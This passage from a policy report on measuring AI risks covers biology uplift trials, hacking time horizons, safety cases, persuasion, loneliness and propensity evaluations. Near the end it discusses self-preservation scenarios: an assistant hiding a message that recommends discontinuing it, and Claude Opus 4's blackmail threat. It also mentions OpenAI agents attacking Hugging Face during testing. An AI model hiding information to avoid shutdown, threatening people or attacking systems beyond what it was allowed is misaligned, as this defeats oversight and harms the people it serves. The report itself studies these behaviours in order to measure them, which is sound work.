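AISI also asks models to write full laboratory protocols. Language models mark each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means that it lacks something essential. To validate the marks, AISI arranged for selected protocols to be tested in a real laboratory. In a separate comparison, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that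 54% of the AI group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

The same confusion affects a widely repeated figure from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and reported that those with AI were "4.16× more accurate". That number is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On one test AI made no clear difference, possibly because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and didn't have to search for it. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, so the study was not a clean randomised trial.

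*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of AI assistance for novices doing physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

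Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Yet METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't tell when a model was wrong and didn't know what to ask next. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone perform a laboratory technique may teach it better than reading about it.

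AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a 68.8% success rate at growing cells, compared with 55.3% for the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

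Two more recent studies asked people to write attack plans that nobody carried out. Amazon's researchers and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested 527 people with little relevant training. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe that study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a much smaller trial by Reflection, Beam's developer.

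| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, published December 2025 | Non-experts | AI or internet only | Feasible written protocol | 4.7 times the odds with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | AI and internet, or internet only | Three core laboratory tasks completed | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | AI or internet only | Accuracy on computer-based problems | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
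| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 527 non-experts | AI or internet search | Experts' ratings of attack plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | 20 novices | Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3 | Score for a written plan | Median of zero in both groups |

All these results quickly become outdated. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and the models they tested are now several generations old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. No laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have tested this year's models on novices. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that high scores did not lead to laboratory success at that time, but weak evidence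 about what a novice could do today. The trial also left out people with some training, who start much closer to the goal.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and 20% can with AI. Any regulator would want to know about a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

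(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 196

or about 200. With 76 people per group, about the size of the laboratory trial, the same method gives a power of only about 40%. With ten per group, an exact test would detect the doubling about 1% of the time.

In Reflection's study, nine of the ten people who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3. The company acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. One non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%, so the study can't rule out that Beam helps a substantial minority of novices. And because both groups used a model, even a large trial that found no difference between them would only have shown that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already provides.

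The problem is worse when few people succeed. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The actual rates were so low that the trial's results are compatible with anything from AI cutting success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

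A trial of the same length with 200 people per group would take about 62,000 hours of participants' time. Evaluators can reduce this by counting intermediate steps, which more people complete, but a regulator then has to decide how dangerous it is for someone to get further and still fail. An agency that can't run a large trial should at least report the largest effect its results don't rule out, because "no significant uplift" is a poor basis for releasing a model if the data are also consistent with a doubling.

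### Hacking: task length and simulated attacks

Hacking tests produce results much faster. On AISI's main hacking suite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

AISI's latest published estimate of the doubling time, from February 2026, is 4.7 months, though newer models have improved faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The steeper trend AISI found with 50 million tokens corresponds to a doubling time nearly 40% shorter. A study by Lyptus Research, which used ten security professionals and a 50% success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All of these estimates imply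 that a year-old assessment of hacking ability is badly out of date.

Time horizons are becoming hard to measure. As of May, AISI's longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. AISI has since put the frontier at about 14 hours with the larger budget, which may be an extrapolation beyond its longest task. It had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

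Individual tasks also don't test whether a model can string many steps together, so AISI built two simulated networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. None of the models it had tested by then finished the industrial attack. A few months later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on the company attack could easily be luck, but the completions show that both can carry out a long attack without human help.

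Their ability to harm a well-defended hospital is less certain. AISI's simulated networks start with the attacker already inside, have no active defenders, and impose no penalty for setting off alarms. Starting inside skips the step at which nine in ten attackers fail in the ministry's example. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evading detection, compared with its predecessor's 51%, even though its overall hacking ability had risen sharply.

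Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics' view that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. The comparison undermines any claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show that either model is safe, because two equally capable models can both threaten hospitals with weak security.

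The ministry also has to ask how long one company's safeguards will matter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A full 100-million-token run of the company attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, one of the open models, and about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so strong safeguards on a closed model may give defenders only a few months to prepare. AISI cautions that open models may not match the recent jumps at the frontier with the same delay.

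### How companies and the EU write thresholds

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 set capability thresholds, and most describe them in words. Anthropic's first threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology required "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Google DeepMind asked whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Of the twelve, xAI and Magic relied most on numerical benchmarks.

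The EU Code requires its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, so a company always has a next threshold to watch for. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules in one document. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could comply with both sets of rules and treat the same test result differently.

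Phrases like "significant uplift" are hard to test because they are vague. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity measured, or the direction of the effect. "Significant" could mean either large or unlikely to be due to chance. A testable claim also needs to specify who is being helped, at which task, and compared with what.

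The choice of baseline can determine the result. OpenAI's threshold compared its model with tools available in 2021, Amazon used today's internet search, and Reflection used another AI model. A 2021 baseline is hard to recreate because search engines now write AI summaries. Hong and colleagues had to block these, and four of their 76 internet-only participants still reported using AI occasionally. But a baseline that is updated as new tools come out has a worse problem, because it can hide how much risk has grown in total. If each of six successive models makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it, no single increase looks alarming, yet together they nearly triple the chance of success.

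Amazon's study is the most thorough published attempt to turn such a phrase into a test. Its researchers decided in advance who counted as a non-expert, which steps a plan had to cover, and how serious an attack it had to aim for. The minimum was 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, acquiring nuclear material and passing it on. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. A result counted as "material uplift" only if the score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale, both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used the model to improve an existing plan.

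The radiological plans met the test for material uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and it reports that the revised version did not exceed the threshold. Experts had rated the model's instructions as good as an expert's in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, but the plans in those fields did not improve enough to count as material uplift.

A cautious regulator might find these criteria too lenient. The 10% rule excludes a rise in the estimated chance of success from 2% to 8%, even though that would quadruple the danger. In biology, the lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6% even with the model's help, so that rating could not have risen by ten points, though a plan could still have qualified on another measure. Gupta and colleagues also corrected for testing many measures at once, which reduces false alarms but makes real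 effects easier to miss. With 20 measures, for example, a study would need almost twice as many people to keep the same statistical power. Still, the criteria give specific numbers that anyone can dispute, unlike the phrase "significantly help".

### Leaving a safety margin

With a safety margin, the extra duties begin before a model reaches the level that officials consider dangerous. The margin allows for errors in one test and for progress before the next.

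Suppose the ministry decides that a model is dangerous once it can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and tests each developer's newest model every six months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.4 between tests, so the duties should begin at about 3.3 hours. If the ministry tests with only 2.5 million tokens, it must also allow for what the model could do with a larger budget. For one model that AISI tested, the larger budget raised the horizon sixfold, and allowing for the same increase here would lower the threshold to 33 minutes. Better and more frequent tests would allow a smaller margin, which gives developers a reason to cooperate with the testing.

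The margin would have to be even wider for an open-weight model. Its developer can't withdraw it when someone invents better tools for it, so the margin has to cover improvements made over the years people will keep using it.

### Safety cases

When a model reaches a threshold, more evidence is due. A safety case is one way to organise that evidence. It begins with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially increase successful attacks on hospitals", breaks the claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. As AISI uses the term, a safety case can cover a model's training as well as its release.

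The simplest argument is that the model is incapable of the harm. AISI published a template for this argument in November 2024, using hacking as the example. The argument is now hard to make for the best models because they have completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. A developer has to argue instead that its safeguards hold. Red teams nearly always break safeguards eventually, so the case depends on how much effort that takes, which attackers would make it, and whether the developer would notice and respond in time.

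For the most capable models, a case made just before release may come too late, because harm can occur earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

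OpenAI had to apply this in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Requiring that evidence before continuing amounts to requiring a safety case for training. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged the evidence and decided how long to wait. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time.

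The main objection to safety cases is that a company that wants to proceed will look for evidence that it can, and a long, orderly document may impress officials more than it should. Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 66% chance that all eight are true. A safety case also can cover only the dangers its writers thought of.

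These are good reasons to distrust a safety case that nobody outside the company has challenged. But a company that releases a model without a written case relies on many of the same assumptions, which are harder to challenge when they are unstated. A regulator could pay an independent team to write the opposing case, and could require every safety case to list the events that would invalidate it, such as a new universal jailbreak or a result above the threshold, but it would still have to be willing to reject weak cases.

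### Risk to society as a whole

Even a sound safety case covers only one model. Critics of model testing can argue that risk to society also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm, what other models they can use, how quickly hospitals repair their software, and how well a health service responds to an outbreak. A model that causes little harm in a country with good defences could be disastrous in one without them. Ten models could also each pass their tests but together make attacks common.

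Capability scores help estimate society-wide risk, though the argument is right that nobody can read that risk from a score alone. In the ministry's example, the model's effect on breaking in was one number in a longer calculation, which would have been worse without it. The other numbers have to come from police records, hospital security audits and expert judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked specialists and forecasters with strong records what the laboratory trial implied for the risk of a human-caused outbreak. They predicted that the likelihood of such an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their estimates of the risk moved much closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's forecasts.

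Agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate. Before they knew the trial's results, forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true rate, and 12% of the other group, about twice the true rate. An agency should therefore publish the forecasts behind its risk estimate as well as the test results, and check the forecasts against what happens. It can do that for hacking, where attacks are frequent enough to count, but it will have to keep relying on judgement for a deliberate outbreak, which may never occur.

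## Measuring effects on people and society

When AI changes how lonely people are, what they believe or what they earn, there is often no single event to count, as there is with an attack on a hospital, and testing the model won't reveal the change. The same chatbot may help one teenager rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend and give another a reason to avoid it. The effect depends on who uses the model, for what and for how long, and on what they would have done otherwise. A change too small to notice in one person can also matter across ten million people.

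A monitoring regime therefore has to study people as well as models, and it needs different methods for different questions.

| Question | Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a system fail some groups more often? | Audit: one test applied to people from each group | Error rates for each group and product | How much harm the errors do in use |
| Does using AI cause a change? | Randomised trial | Cause and effect, for the people and period studied | Effects over many years, or on people who would never volunteer |
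| Do users change over time? | Panel: the same people questioned repeatedly | Which change came first | Cause, if something else drives both changes |
| What do people use AI for? | Usage data | Behaviour on a large scale | Why they do it and what happens to them afterwards |
| How common is a use or a feeling? | Survey | Differences by age or country | Cause, or behaviour that people forget or hide |
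| Is the country changing? | Official statistics | Long trends in jobs, pay or health | How much of a trend is due to AI |

### Face recognition: from one audit to a standing programme

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on faces grouped by gender and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Whittlestone and Clark note that IBM responded by updating its system to reduce the bias. The audit was a one-off, and nobody had a duty to repeat it.

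NIST's 2019 tests examined a different task, recognising whether two photographs show the same person, in more than a hundred systems. For many systems, the rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others, but a few of the most accurate showed hardly any difference. A buyer could therefore see that the problem was avoidable and which products avoided it.

NIST could do this within about a year because it was already running regular tests of face-recognition products. It had large collections of photographs, a fixed procedure, and developers who wanted to be ranked. *Gender Shades* had built on a dataset and method NIST developed earlier. From 2017 developers could submit a new algorithm at any time, and NIST has also reported demographic results for later submissions. In 2023 it renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and moved tasks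 such as estimating age to a separate series.

Even a very good audit measures only error rates. A shop might check visitors against a list of suspected thieves, using a system that wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 visitors from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another. If each group makes 20,000 visits a month, the system will wrongly flag about one person from the first group every five months and 20 people from the second every month. The audit supplies the two error rates, but the shop has to supply the number of visits and explain what its guards do after an alert.

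### Persuasion: a very large trial

Persuasion is easier than most social effects to study in a randomised trial, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can measure opinions immediately afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, is the largest study so far. Researchers from AISI, which led the work, and several universities recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models. In the treatment group, researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

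The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group, and conversations with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The experiments also compared possible sources of persuasive power. Using ten times more computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently in the later stages, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also gave a small open model a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government that tested only the largest models for persuasion would miss a system like this.

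Giving the model personal information about the participant, a common worry, added less than half a point on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, but the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% under this instruction.

These effects are large for political persuasion, but they come from a paid survey. Participants seem to have been interested, since they stayed for seven turns on average when two were enough to get paid. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that many people would choose long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. The participants also heard from only one side and rated statements instead of voting. The models date from May 2025 or earlier.

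The effect on public opinion depends on how many voters have these conversations. As a rough calculation, if a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, 4 of which last a month, the lasting effect is 4 points per person. Average opinion then moves by 0.08 points if 2% of voters have such a conversation, and by 2 points if half of them do, which could matter in a close referendum. The trial measured the initial and lasting effects, but only usage data can show what percentage of voters have these conversations.

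Knowing how much ordinary campaigning persuades people also helps in judging AI's effect. Earlier studies compared AI with human advertisements only indirectly, using results from other experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven newer models with real campaign advertisements in two survey experiments. An agency could repeat that comparison at each election, with the same questions and current models.

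### Companionship: why a correlation is not enough

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who had reported more loneliness. The researchers caution that they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains both.

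Such a correlation can easily arise even if AI companions have no effect on anyone. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely people try a companion, as do a quarter of the rest. Of the 325 users, 46% would be lonely, compared with 22% of the non-users. Companions would therefore seem to double the rate of loneliness.

National trends don't settle the question either. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while people were using chatbots in more personal ways. But chatbots are unlikely to explain much of the fall, because only 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with one.

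A panel study can at least show what changed first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes one that followed more than 2,000 people for 12 months and recorded major life events, which helps rule out some other explanations. But a panel study can't prove the article's headline claim that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", because researchers can't record everything that changes in a person's life.

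Panel studies also lose participants over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) responded. If the people who became loneliest were also the least likely to respond, those who did would look healthier than the original group. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

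Randomised trials assign AI use by chance, so lonely people's greater tendency to choose AI can't skew the results. The results so far are modest. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked daily to the companion app Replika or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among the 183 participants over 21 days. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while texting a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

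Those trials assigned people to use a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid existing users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

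Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. In open-ended answers, some explained that they had started asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. If that explanation is right, testing only companion apps would miss an important cause of loneliness.

The evidence is not yet strong. The researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. Participants knew which group they were in, and everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample excluded the people most attached to it. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%). Two weeks without AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

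A trial that settled the question Gallup left open would recruit people who already use AI companions and randomly assign them to continue as usual, to pause for eight weeks, or to pause and spend the time texting another person. Researchers would measure loneliness before, during and some months after the pause, check use from logs, and keep questioning people who broke the rules. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power, from a single measurement at the end, would take

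2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people per group. Measuring the same people beforehand would reduce that number. The trial would show what happens when users stop, which may differ from what happens when someone starts.

Such a trial would need safeguards. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of students who used a companion chatbot, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. It suggests that companions may be vital support for students in acute distress. Researchers would have to exclude people in crisis and offer human support to anyone who got worse. With minors, it would be safer to test a change to the product, such as reducing the chatbot's tendency to seek a relationship with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested such a change by setting this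 tendency to different strengths and following participants over 20 daily sessions.

### Work: hours, output and jobs

AI can affect workers' hours, output and quality of work in different ways. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working hours when people gave up AI. Those people may have done less in the same time, so the finding doesn't show that AI was useless at work. To measure productivity, researchers must give people the same tasks with and without AI and record both the time taken and the quality of the result.

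UK AISI and the British government's new Future of Work Unit ran a pilot study of this kind, published in February 2026, on how much AI models speed up common workplace tasks. Measuring the work directly is important because workers misjudge the benefit. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

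A government can learn little about jobs from task results alone, even accurate ones. If AI saves a quarter of the time on tasks that fill 30% of an employee's week, it saves 7.5% of the week. The employer can use that time to do more work, improve its quality or cut staff, depending on demand for the product. A statistical office can look for effects on employment and pay by comparing how both have changed since before AI spread in occupations that use a lot of AI and in those that use little. It would still have to rule out other causes, such as a rise in interest rates that affected the same occupations.

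### Counting use without reading conversations

Governments need usage data to estimate an effect across a country from the effect on one person, but few people would want officials reading their chats. AISI has shown that some usage data can come from public sources. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or act on something, and used an American database of occupations to judge how serious the decisions are in each kind of work.

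Stein also had download counts for 3,854 of the servers that offer such tools. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Tools that let agents act, for example by editing files or sending emails, grew from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Most of these served medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. AISI tried out the method with Britain's financial authorities to track these financial tools.

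Published tools can also give early warning. A developer released an unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one in its own product and eight months before OpenAI did.

But download counts can overstate or understate use. Someone may download a tool and never run it, or install it once for thousands of employees, and tools that companies build for themselves don't appear in public collections at all. The geographical figures, which put about half of use in the United States, come from a download service that mainly serves Western developers. The method is better at showing the direction of change than the amount of use.

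Developers can analyse actual conversations to count how often people use AI for different purposes. OpenAI's study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Anthropic's Clio system has a model summarise conversations and remove private details, then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small, so analysts see topics and totals instead of the conversations.

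Gallup found that a third of young people use AI as a companion, while in OpenAI's study relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. Both can be true, because the studies cover different people, and the first figure counts people while the second counts messages. If 100 people each send 100 messages, and 33 of them each send six of those messages for company, then a third of the people use AI as a companion but only about 2% of the messages are of that kind. A regulator should ask for both figures, and for the distribution among heavy users, who could be few but badly affected.

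### What only companies can see

A developer can follow an account for years and see when the user starts talking to the chatbot at three in the morning, whether this began after an update, and whether the user leaves. It can also run a trial on millions of people by giving half of them a slightly different version. Outsiders can't track users or run trials this way without the company's help, and companies decide which categories to count and when to publish.

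Researchers have to find substitutes, such as asking participants to share their usage records. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 326 participants did so at the follow-up. Two weeks after the trial, people in the 14-day group reported using AI much less than those in the one-day group, but the records showed no significant difference. People who share their records may not be typical, though, and those worried about their own use might be the least willing to share.

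The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it covers a chatbot only if regulators classify it as one of these. A monitoring regime could go further by requiring large developers to publish a fixed set of aggregate figures every quarter, such as hours of use by age group and the share of users who have long personal conversations every day. Approved researchers could also run their own analyses on the company's computers and take away only the results. That would protect privacy reasonably well, but the company would still control how it recorded the data, so an independent party would have to check the records.

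### Whether governments should set the measures

Some institutes have moved away from these subjects. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became CAISI that June, with an emphasis on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. UK AISI still does some work on effects on people and society. Besides the productivity pilot, it has this year published research on how to reduce chatbots' flattery of users and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

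There is a reasonable case for the narrower remit. Nearly everyone agrees that a successful attack on a hospital is bad, but people disagree about whether a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening is being helped or harmed. Official measures could make one side's values look like scientific findings. A security institute that publishes on politically contested subjects may also lose the support it needs for its other work.

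Different measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a hospital uses software to predict which patients will miss an appointment in two groups of 1,000, and 200 patients in the first group and 100 in the second will miss theirs. The software correctly flags 80% of them in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so it seems to treat the groups equally. But 160 of the 240 flags in the first group are right, or 67%, compared with 80 of 170 in the second, or 47%. If the hospital gives flagged patients' slots to others, it will be wrong more often about patients in the second group. As long as the groups miss appointments at different rates, only perfect software could equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a flag, and statistics can't determine which kind of equality matters more.

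This is a good argument against an official pass mark for fairness, but not against official measurement. A government can publish both figures and leave the choice to legislators or courts. It can also ask the same questions about loneliness every year without declaring what level of chatbot use is healthy, once it has checked that the questions have construct validity. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments bring experts together to look for measures they can agree on where researchers have proposed many competing ones, as they have for bias in text.

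National statistical offices could do this work instead of a security institute. They already run large household surveys, know how to protect personal data, and in many countries are legally independent of ministers. Adding a few questions on AI use to an existing survey of health or employment would cost far less than setting up a new panel. Waiting would lose baseline data, because nobody can go back later and ask people how they lived before they used AI. Zhao and colleagues point out that as non-users become rarer, it will be harder to study what happens when people first adopt AI.

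## Looking for risks that no test was written for

The health ministry tests for hacking because it fears hacking, and researchers ask chatbot users about loneliness because they suspect that chatbot use and loneliness are linked. But AI systems also do things nobody suspected. Researchers often call these "emergent", a word they use for abilities that appear unexpectedly in larger models, tendencies that nobody trained into a model, and behaviour that arises only when many agents interact. An agency has to look for each in a different way.

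### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the improvement. If abilities really appear this way, tests of this year's models are a poor guide to what next year's models can do.

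In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and three successive models get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their chances of getting the whole answer right are 0.1%, 3% and 35%. A test that gives credit for each digit shows steady progress, while one that requires the exact answer shows a jump.

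Later research supports parts of both positions. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their general error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even with a smoother scoring rule. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that training small models further on a task can reveal an ability early, which let them predict some jumps in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

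The jump can matter to a regulator even if the scoring rule explains it. A ten-step attack on a hospital also succeeds only if every step works, so steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden rise in danger. The agency should therefore record how many steps each model completes as well as how often it finishes, because the number of steps gives earlier warning.

### Testing what a model tends to do

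A propensity evaluation tests how likely a model is to behave in some way, rather than whether it can. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, which usually declined to produce harmful text, although jailbreaks showed that it could. Evaluators build a scenario in which the model could do something its users wouldn't want, without being told to. They run it many times, change one detail, and see whether the rate of bad behaviour changes.

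In one of AISI's scenarios, an AI assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see first, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Suppose the assistant hides that message in 6% of runs. It might be acting to preserve itself, or it might have misunderstood what counts as important. If the rate stays at 6% when the evaluator removes the threat to the assistant, self-preservation is probably not the explanation.

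A single striking transcript can't show which of these explanations is right. Like Claude Opus 4's blackmail threat, it also doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, reports that the first versions of its scenarios typically produced no bad behaviour. The researchers had to change the scenarios until some appeared.

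Searching this way can create false findings, just as keeping the best of 20 prompts inflates a score. Suppose a researcher tries 40 versions of a scenario that threatens the model, keeps the one that produces the most bad behaviour, then removes the threat and runs it again. The rate of bad behaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, and the researcher may conclude that the model was protecting itself. To reduce this problem, the AISI team tested its changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of details, instead of on the case most likely to produce bad behaviour.

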